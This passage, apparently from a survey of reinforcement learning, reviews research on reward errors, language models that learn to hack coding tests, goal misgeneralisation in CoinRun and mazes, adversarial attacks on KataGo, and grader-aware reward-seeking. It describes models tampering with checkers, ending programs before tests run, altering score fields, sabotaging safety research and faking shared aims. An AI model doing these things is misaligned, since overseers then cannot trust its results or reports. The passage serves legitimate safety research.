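| An answer gets a wrong score, below the policy's initial average | It is not the best answer | Usually harmless |
| An answer gets a wrong score of any size | It starts out very unlikely | Harmless for a limited time |
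| A middling answer gets a low score | It starts out more likely than the best answer | Can speed up training |

The earlier example with three actions shows how the surprising result in the last row can arise. In the slower of its two runs, the policy spent thousands of steps stuck on the second-best action, which was worth 0.9. If the designers wrongly score that action at 0.1, the same as the worst one, training no longer raises its probability. With a step size of 2/5, the probability of the best action then passes 90% after about 200 steps.

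Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best answer starts out rare enough. However, their lower bound on the ratio between the two training times grows very slowly. It is of order p^(−1/13), where p is the best answer's initial probability, so p has to fall by a factor of 10 trillion to raise the bound tenfold. The real advantage can be much larger than the bound, as the three-action example shows.

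The result for unlikely answers guarantees that training on the proxy gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward up to time T, if the answers with wrong scores start out rare enough. When each answer has its own score, the required starting probability shrinks as e^(−10T). For a training time of 5 (five steps of size 1), that factor is about 2 × 10⁻²². The bound is pessimistic, but some time limit is unavoidable, because in Geodesic's simulations a rare hack with the highest reward eventually took over.

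Shang and colleagues tested the theory's practical use on reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Reward models are usually judged by how often they rank the preferred answer first. Ignoring errors that are harmless according to the theory usually made this measure better at predicting which reward model would work best. Even so, the adjusted measure's correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

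They also studied partial credit, using prompts that each imposed two constraints on the answer. One reward gave the model 0.5 for each constraint it met, and a stricter one gave 1 only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the starting model, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the stricter reward taught both. When the two constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

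### Language models that learn to hack

An agent that starts from random behaviour has to find a loophole by chance. The language models in the following experiments had already learned a great deal about tests, scores and cheating from pre-training, and this affected what they learned from reinforcement.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) describes four "vulnerability games", each with a deliberate flaw. Models learned to behave safely only in situations that resembled tests, to overstate how often their answers were correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter a score field they could access. Ordinary performance measures sometimes stayed level or improved, so someone watching only those would have missed the problem. The habits carried over to other tasks in limited ways, and student models acquired them through fine-tuning on the outputs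 of a model that already had them. In several cases, a habit was harder to remove when a model had learned it through reinforcement learning than through this kind of fine-tuning.

Learning to hack can also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported training models on coding tasks that were open to cheating. The models' instructions, or synthetic documents added to their earlier training, described the hacks. One hack ended the program before the tests ran, and another made every comparison come out true. Models that learned to hack went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and pretend to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy they tried was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacks, but mostly without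 the wider misbehaviour.

Two groups have tried to reproduce this with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Even when the instructions described the hacks and forbade them, all four models learned to hack in most settings. The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The four runs they highlight as the most misaligned in this setting had average misbehaviour rates of 4% to 6% across six tests. One 7-billion-parameter model that had learned about the hacks from documents averaged 13%, mostly because it framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of the trials in one test.

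Training objectives commonly include a penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a safeguard. In these experiments, models trained with this penalty still learned to hack, and their written reasoning more often misleadingly described an honest attempt at the problem.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in a model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that a correct solution would fail and a hack would pass. Models that learned to hack did so almost every time by the end of training. Their misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across runs. Inoculation prompting lowered the scores to about the level of models that had never learned to hack. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so its effect may depend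 on the model or the set-up.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of hacking and defended this view when challenged. Yet after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than without the documents. Documents that linked hacking to new ethical views did shape the model's later behaviour as intended. Jose and Stastny therefore argue that such documents can add an association but do not easily override one the model already has, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

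If they are right, how misbehaviour spreads depends on what the model learned in pre-training. The cleaning robot's table contains no associations from pre-training, so learning to drop dust would not change how the robot behaves elsewhere.

Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty reward in place. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the file that checked the answer. When the training prompt included an added hint, two models exploited the loophole almost every time, and when researchers removed the hint, the models almost never did. The hack then depends on the prompt, but the model has still practised it throughout training. Repairing the reward is the more direct remedy. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour, and that reducing reward hacking becomes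 harder as models advance.

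## When training cannot tell the intended goal from another

Suppose the reward function is correct and training has found an optimal policy. In the ten-cell corridor, with the coin always in cell 10 and episodes beginning in random cells, "go to the coin" and "go right" still earn the same return. If someone then moves the coin to cell 1, a policy that goes to the coin collects it, but one that goes right walks to cell 10 and stays there.

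Many other policies fit the training equally well. If the policy takes both the agent's cell and the coin's cell as input, there are 90 states in which the agent has yet to reach the coin. Training with the coin in cell 10 covers nine of them. An optimal policy has to go right in those nine but can take either action in the other 81, so 2⁸¹ deterministic policies, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, are optimal in training.

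Two goals can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity". Longer training and better optimisers do not remove this ambiguity, because expected return is an average over the situations that occur in training, and a state that never occurs contributes nothing to the average or its gradient.

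The agent's behaviour in the other 81 states depends on how it stores its policy. A table keeps its initial entries for those states, so an agent that started with a uniform policy still acts at random in them. A network shares parameters between states, so training on nine states also changes what the agent does in the other 81, and the reward does not determine how.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

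In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little of the original reward, because it appears to optimise a different one. They call the original reward the intended objective and the other the behavioural objective. Because the agent need only appear to optimise the behavioural objective, the definition applies whatever the network represents internally.

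An agent that wanders at random in a new corridor also earns little reward, but Langosco and colleagues call that a capability failure. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad states, while an incapable one can only cause accidents.

They also give a formal test, which compares two explanations of the agent's path. In the first, the agent pursues one of a list of possible goals, and the path's probability is the average over those goals. In the second, the agent has no goal and follows a simple rule that maps each observation to an action, and the path's probability is the average over such rules. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the return is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation.

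Langosco and colleagues tried the test on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. The test gave a 99.99% probability that a path leading efficiently to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and a 7% probability for a path that mostly wandered because the starting point had moved. The test needs a list of candidate goals and quickly requires too much computation as environments get larger, so for their video games they judged the agents' goals from behaviour.

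### Coins, cheese and keys

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid obstacles and monsters on the way to a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right end. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

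Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and a larger share reduced it further. Even agents trained without such levels missed the coin less often than they would have if they could not see it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. Much of the apparent success in such tests therefore comes from coins that happen to lie on the agent's route.

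This behaviour could also come from a goal of reaching the wall rather than going right, since the coin in training lay next to a wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned a different substitute for the coin than the policy had. Its value estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

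The same group trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Spreading the cheese over a region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is an error depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek yellow objects or lines, and the training levels were consistent with both goals.

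A third environment contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key and was the only way to earn a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. It had learned to pursue keys even when they no longer helped it earn a reward.

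### Which goal the network learns

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some other goal must correlate with the intended one in training but not later. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, but the network might still learn the intended goal. They expect it to learn the other goal instead when that goal uses simpler features or is easier to learn because it provides more frequent feedback.

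To study which goals agents learn, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Most of the agents then trained again with another object. The test mazes each contained two objects, in 276 combinations, although the agents had never had to choose between objects in training.

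The agents' choices were still fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young scored the objects so that the difference between two scores gave an estimate of how often the agent reached one object before the other. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs that had not been used to fit them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, though both studies used PPO and convolutional networks. There may be no simple rule for which feature matters more.

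Goals learned in the first round of training often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, all values start at 0 and the fixed level is 2. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A red ring is then worth 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to ring. Cross is still worth 1, so the agent prefers a blue cross to a blue ring, although its latest training rewarded only rings.

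Swapping the order of the two rounds reverses that preference, so earlier training helps to break the tie, much as the starting policy does between actions with equal rewards. The full model also allows for agents learning some features faster than others or confusing them with each other. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. All the agents navigated the same kind of maze, and each training sequence was run with only one random seed.

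### Rare situations and worst-case regret

Ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal even when a small share of the training levels distinguishes that goal from the intended one, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. This is possible because ordinary training maximises the average return over levels and never reaches the maximum exactly.

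Suppose the coin in the corridor is in cell 1 in one out of every 100 training episodes, and returns range from 0 to 1. A policy that always goes right loses at most 1 in each of those episodes and nothing in the others. Its average return is therefore within 0.01 of the best, so training that stops within that margin does not rule it out.

The theorem has the same form. Let α be the share of revealing levels in training and β their share in later use, and suppose that pursuing the substitute goal can reduce the return by more than C in each of them. If training guarantees only an average return within ε of the best, and α is at most ε, then some policy that meets this guarantee pursues the substitute goal everywhere and falls more than βC short of the best return in later use. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the shortfall is at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in later use.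 The theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training to minimise the worst-case regret instead. Regret in a level is the shortfall from the best expected return achievable there, and the worst case is the largest regret across levels. If the policy can observe which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it meets later. The policy that always goes right has a regret of 1 when the coin is in cell 1 and the agent starts in cell 2, however rare that corridor is.

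Maximising the worst-case return would not work, because some mazes wall off the cheese. Every policy earns 0 in those mazes, so training that focuses on the levels with the lowest return would focus on them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the agents failed even in ordinary levels. Minimising regret avoids this problem because an impossible level has a regret of 0 and so gets no weight.

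In practice, a second algorithm, called the adversary, searches for levels where the current policy has high regret, and the agent then trains on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training in three grid worlds. The cheese usually lay in a corner in the first and on a dish in the second, while the third had keys and chests. They varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from another from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

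Ordinary training led to the wrong goal until revealing levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method generalised correctly at 1%. The best combination, an adversary that could edit levels and exact values for the best possible return, did well in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested.

Those exact values came from a program written to solve each kind of level, and designers of a harder task would not have such a program. The practical alternative is to treat the highest return the agent has achieved in a level as the best possible return. This underestimates regret in levels where the agent has never done well. In the key task, the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate.

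The adversary also has to find levels that distinguish the intended goal from the other one. One method could only reuse levels that random sampling had already produced, so it failed when these distinguishing levels were very rare. When the training distribution contained none, a method could succeed only if it could create them by editing levels, for instance by moving the cheese. Mapping performance by cheese position also showed that an otherwise successful agent failed at some positions.

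The guarantee requires that designers can train in levels that distinguish the intended goal from the other, and that the reward is correct in those levels. If the policy cannot observe everything about the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound weakens by that amount.

### Asking, checking and choosing between goals

Armstrong and colleagues instead let the agent form more than one hypothesis about the reward. Their agent collected images from 50 CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen candidate, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels. An agent that maximised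 the average of the two candidates, without human help, collected it in 65.4%.

Their paper's title calls this "solving" goal misgeneralisation, which is too strong because the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The method also needs experience of the new situations in advance, and it helps only if the intended goal is among the candidates. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to build on.

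An agent could also ask for help in unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tests several measures of uncertainty for deciding when to ask, again in CoinRun. It reports how performance varies with how often the agent asks, but the reward does not account for the supervisor's time. An agent might never ask for help if it is confident when it runs past a coin.

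*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns agents that propose their own targets and use a separate estimator to reject unsuitable ones. Better estimates of feasibility can remove some bad targets, but they would not remove the right-hand wall in CoinRun, because it is a feasible target.

For language models, designers can reward intermediate steps as well as final answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for this approach comes mainly from mathematics, where each step can be checked on its own. It does not show that such rewards detect an agent that pursues the wrong objective over a long task.

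### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned by self-play and became far stronger than any human. Idealised self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which gave some reason to expect such training to leave few weaknesses.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

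One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that contained the trap. The original attacker soon won almost no games, but it regained much of its success after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained it on its own games.

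The table gives the results of ring attacks by attackers trained or adapted for each defence. Visits measure how much the program searches before each move.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on trap positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on trap positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
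| Trained on trap positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 visits. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the nine-round version, won 81% of games against that version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

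Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that uses no ring and leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. Because the ring attack also worked against the transformer, they suspect the weakness comes from self-play itself, in which a program faces only opponents that choose moves the way it does. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed the attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of programs trained this way.

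These defeats are failures of capability, not goal misgeneralisation. Nothing suggests that KataGo chooses moves for any goal other than winning when it builds the ring. It misjudges the position and predicts a win. But the cause is the same as in the corridor. Excellent results in the situations that training produces put no limit on errors in other situations.

### How broad is broad enough

All these agents may simply have needed more varied training. The CoinRun results support this explanation, since varying 2% of levels made a large difference. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere, because the network generalised from those positions to the rest.

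The original CoinRun agents had already trained on 100,000 different levels. The obstacles and layout varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. To rule out unintended goals by adding variety, designers have to identify, by knowledge or luck, which features to vary. For example, moving the coin around does not reveal whether the agent is looking for its colour or its shape.

Training is "broad enough" in one sense if it covers every situation. If the corridor agent trains with itself and the coin in every combination of cells, it encounters all 90 states, and an optimal policy has to go to the coin in each. This works only where designers can list all the situations in advance.

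A weaker standard is that, for every other goal the network might learn, training includes situations where pursuing that goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one. These situations must be frequent enough that their share of training, multiplied by the average loss in them, exceeds the shortfall that training tolerates. If going right loses an average of 0.5 in the corridors where it earns less reward, and training stops within 0.01 of the best return, more than 2% of corridors must be of this kind. Training that minimises worst-case regret doesn't need these situations to be frequent, but it still has to find them.

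Even this standard excludes only policies that pursue the other goal consistently. A policy can behave as intended in the revealing situations that training includes and differently in others. Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model that, after reinforcement learning on three of six sets of labelled questions, refused to answer the other three. They designed the model to fail in this way, so it shows only that such failures are possible.

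The Go experiments are a less artificial example. After nine rounds of training against attacks, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but it still lost to a new variant of the same trap that humans find no harder to avoid. Defending against a known attack took little computing power, while finding new ones took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go program fully. Go is an easier case than most because it has fixed rules, a small choice of moves and a reward that is certainly correct.

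Some differences between the intended goal and another goal cannot appear in training at all. In Barzdukas and colleagues' example, questions are labelled by year, and a model in training has not yet seen next year's tasks. If a model can tell training from use, "do this during training" fits every training situation as well as "do this always". A model might also learn to seek the reward itself, which requires the same actions as pursuing the intended goal as long as every reward in training is correct.

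## Whether the trained policy aims at reward

Designers can rule out an unintended goal by adding training situations where pursuing that goal earns less reward. This does not work when the unintended goal is reward itself, because an agent that correctly predicts what will earn reward, and then does it, earns at least as much as any other agent in every training situation.

But earning reward does not show that an agent has this goal. Suppose an agent has learned to walk to the coin at the right-hand end of the corridor. The designers then announce that the coin now earns nothing and standing in cell 1 earns a reward of 1. A policy stored as a table takes only the cell as input, so the announcement can't affect it, and it keeps going right. An agent that understood the announcement but whose goal was the coin would keep going right too. Only an agent that had been going right for the sake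 of reward would turn round, yet all three could have identical training records.

Researchers define aiming at reward in different ways. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. This definition concerns only the agent's choices. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their definition includes models that pursue the grader's approval only as a means to something else.

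### Turner's argument

Turner, an alignment researcher who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, explains the reinforcement learning update with the example of someone eating a slice of pizza. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as the thought that the shop is nearby or that a hungry person should pick up the slice in front of them. Few of these thoughts are about reward. The most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimiser is to already make choices for the sake of reward, because the update can then strengthen the thoughts behind those choices.

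His second example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot later works out that the button changes how it will act in future. It has never acted in order to cause such changes, so its training has not made it inclined to press the button itself. If it cares about tidying, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of binning rubbish.

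In Turner's corrected account, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations and shapes the network accordingly. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but corrected this a few months later because it is not true of policy gradients in general. If an action earns more than the baseline, REINFORCE makes that action more likely in similar situations. The update weakens a part of the network that had lowered the action's score, even though that part was also active before the reward.

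Turner argues that designers who keep whatever earns a high reward need not end up with agents that want reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, he notes, but did not produce animals that aim at it. He also points out that selection for reward is selection for everything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects as for getting reward.

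Turner also rejects the appeal to convergence theorems. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world would be enormously rewarding. Value iteration repeatedly updates a table of state values, so the drug's high value would spread back through every state on the way to it, as the coin's value does in the corridor. Eventually the learner would set off to find the drug. People don't do this because they never try most drugs. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so it could not meet the theorems' condition on visits.

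This is right about irreversible actions, but much training happens in simulations that designers can reset. A corridor agent with a uniform policy and a reward button within reach will probably press the button within a few steps, and the updates will make pressing more likely. Turner accepts this and advises keeping the button away from an agent until it can model what pressing would do. But an agent that has learned to press the button need not be aiming at reward. If its policy is a table and the designers disconnect the button, it keeps pressing until further training changes the table.

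### Replies to the argument

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in a comment under the post that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first approach over time. He thought incomplete exploration would prevent this only if the reward matched task completion perfectly, which he called "an extremely strong condition".

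Suppose a grader makes a mistake on 1% of tasks, rewarding a wrong answer instead of the right one. A strategy of always completing the task earns 0.99 on average, and a strategy of predicting the grader's mistakes earns 1. If a policy starts out using the second strategy 0.1% of the time and the first otherwise, exact policy gradient with a step size of 1 needs about 50,000 steps to make the second more common. The natural gradient needs about 700. This small mismatch between the reward and the task therefore eventually determines which strategy the policy favours, but a training run might end before then.

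Other commenters disagreed about how often such mismatches matter. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that, when people supply the reward, an agent can almost always get slightly more of it by working out which action will please them most. Steve Byrnes answered that other influences, such as regularisation (a penalty that favours some settings of the network over others), could outweigh a slightly higher reward. He also suggested that an agent that already wants to complete tasks and understands its own training might avoid exploring actions that would change what it wants.

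The argument also depends on the algorithm. A model-based agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions, including rewards, and its planner picks the actions with the highest predicted return. Such an agent aims at predicted reward by construction. In 2023 Turner added a note to his post limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which have no such planner.

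Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, argued that this limit does not settle the matter, because a model-free method can train a network that itself plans for reward. A variant of the corridor shows a simple step in that direction. A coin is hidden at one end, equally likely to be left or right, and the agent plays ten episodes in the same corridor. Each episode starts in the middle and stops when the agent reaches either end. The network has a memory and receives its latest reward as an input. A policy that ignores this input collects 5 coins on average, while a policy that tries one end and switches if it earns nothing there collects 9.5. REINFORCE contains no planner, but it favours the second policy, which uses reward to decide where to go. If the designers later gave the reward at the end without the coin, this policy would go there.

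Turner's distinction between earning reward and aiming at it still holds after these replies. His point about the theorems also holds, for the further reason that they describe what a policy does, and several motives can produce the same policy. His claim that selection equally favours reward and its correlates is true only while the two coincide exactly, which is rare when the reward comes from imperfect tests or human raters. His prediction that intelligent agents would value reward only as a secondary motive is an empirical claim, and it may be true of some kinds of agent but not others.

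### What the starting policy already knows

A small network with random weights has no representation of reward for an update to strengthen. In the ordinary corridor, its only input is the agent's cell, and reward affects it only through changes to its weights. Training could build a representation of reward if the network had inputs that made one useful, as in the ten-episode corridor.

Unlike a policy that starts from random behaviour, a language model can reason about graders before it receives any reward, because its pre-training text includes descriptions of unit tests, exam marking and reinforcement learning. This weakens the comparison with evolution, which had no animals to select from that understood genetic fitness. Turner noted in 2022 that starting from a pre-trained language model changes the initial computations in a way he had not yet analysed.

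*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates. If a model reasons about its grader in one answer out of 10,000, a run that samples a million answers will contain about 100 such answers for training to reinforce. If the rate is one in a trillion, the run will almost certainly contain none.

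Models now reason about graders without special prompting. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) studied such reasoning in frontier models, and Højmark and colleagues report that it became more common during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model. In one transcript they chose as an illustration, the user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model decides to satisfy the grader.

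However, the written reasoning is an incomplete record. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about grading. When researchers suppressed an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a transcript because it indicates that the model was using the representation to earn reward.

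### Selection among motives

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, combine the effects of reward and the starting point. In their model, training favours a cognitive pattern to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that gets it selected, but the result also depends on how likely the pattern was at the start. They use "motivation" loosely, to describe the AI's behaviour without implying anything about its internal mechanisms. Wanting every opening bracket in a piece of code to have a closing one would count as a motivation.

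They compare this to Bayesian updating, in which a prior belief combines with evidence. The natural policy gradient makes the comparison exact for two patterns A and B:

log-odds of A after training = log-odds of A before training + α × (sum of A's reward lead over B)

where the sum runs over all the updates and α is the step size. If the two patterns earn the same reward, the sum is zero and only the starting odds matter. Under the ordinary gradient the pattern that starts ahead increases its lead, as in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*.

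Readers of Mallen and Shlegeris's post pointed out that its model leaves out reflection, in which a capable AI thinks about its own motives and perhaps revises them. They also pointed out that the model assumes a clear boundary between training and use, which would disappear if AI systems kept learning after release.

*Physics of RL* (2026) applies the idea to reward-seeking. It sorts a model's answers into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, so that the average reward in one environment is

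pS + (1 − p)L

where p is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, S is the average reward of answers that use it, and L is the average reward of the others. L stands for local skill, meaning habits that work in that environment. All three quantities change during training. Suppose p starts out tiny and S starts above L. Reward-seeking then has an advantage, but nearly all the practice goes into improving L. If L catches up before p has grown, reward-seeking stays rare.

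Adding environments changes the outcome of this race if reward-seeking transfers between them and local skills do not. Suppose reward-seeking reasoning starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In every environment, it initially earns 0.6 more than the local habit, and this lead shrinks steadily to zero over 100 updates in that environment as the habit improves. Each update multiplies the odds of reward-seeking in all environments by e^(0.1 × lead), as the natural gradient does with a step size of 0.1. Training always lasts 1,000 updates in total.

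| Environments | Updates in each | Rise in log-odds | Final probability of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 500 | 6 | 4% |
| 4 | 250 | 12 | 94% |
| 10 | 100 | 30 | Over 99.99% |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. With one environment, the local habit catches up with reward-seeking after 100 updates, and the remaining 900 give reward-seeking no further advantage. With ten environments, the agent has to learn a new local habit in each, so reward-seeking keeps some advantage throughout.

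If local skills transferred perfectly, the ten environments would be equivalent to one, and the final probability would be 0.2% again. By the same calculation, varied training also favours any other strategy that transfers well, such as arithmetic or following the user's instructions. If following instructions earns as much reward as reward-seeking does, reward-seeking gains no advantage over it. Turner made part of this point in 2022, when he wrote that a broad range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might reinforce reward-based thinking from many directions, but would select just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities.

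*Physics of RL* trains its simulated agents until they stop changing, so adding environments also adds training. It finds that enough environments can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very unlikely. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the boundary where it becomes dominant is roughly a straight line, so dividing the initial probability by a given factor always multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same amount. In the example above, the number needed grows much more slowly, logarithmically as the initial odds shrink, because the natural gradient, unlike the ordinary one, strengthens rare patterns as fast as common ones.

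The straight boundary persisted in simulations where environments differed and skills transferred better between similar ones. But the toy model makes the strong assumptions that reward-seeking is a single quantity, that transfer between environments adds up linearly, and that no local skill improves the reward-seeking answers. It also leaves out the length that reasoning about the grader adds to each answer, which would matter if training penalised long answers.

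Testing such models requires measuring the same quantities in real training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

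A simpler formula shows why identifying the pressure is difficult. If a share f of a model's answers to a question has some trait, the natural gradient changes that share at the rate

f(1 − f) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

Reinforcement training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't raise the score. For example, if a model's most careful answers score higher and also happen to mention the grader, mentioning the grader becomes more common too.

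### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed to match. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because models often recognise such statements as signs of a test. In one transcript, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so what looked like loyalty to users was an attempt to score well.

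The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains models on invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that treat a false claim as established fact. The claims concerned harmless choices in Python code: a compact list comprehension or an explicit loop, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. For each set of claims, the researchers generated about 4,600 documents, totalling about 10 million tokens. The documents described what someone preferred or rewarded but never showed a model acting on it, so that the trained model could not simply copy the behaviour.

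Changing only a model's belief about the grader did not work, because the model might infer that users share the grader's taste and adopt it for the users' sake. The researchers saw inferences like this in preliminary tests. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured list comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions.

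They therefore gave each model two opposing claims. In one copy of the model, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and in the other copy the preferences are reversed. If R is the rate at which a copy writes comprehensions, the measure is

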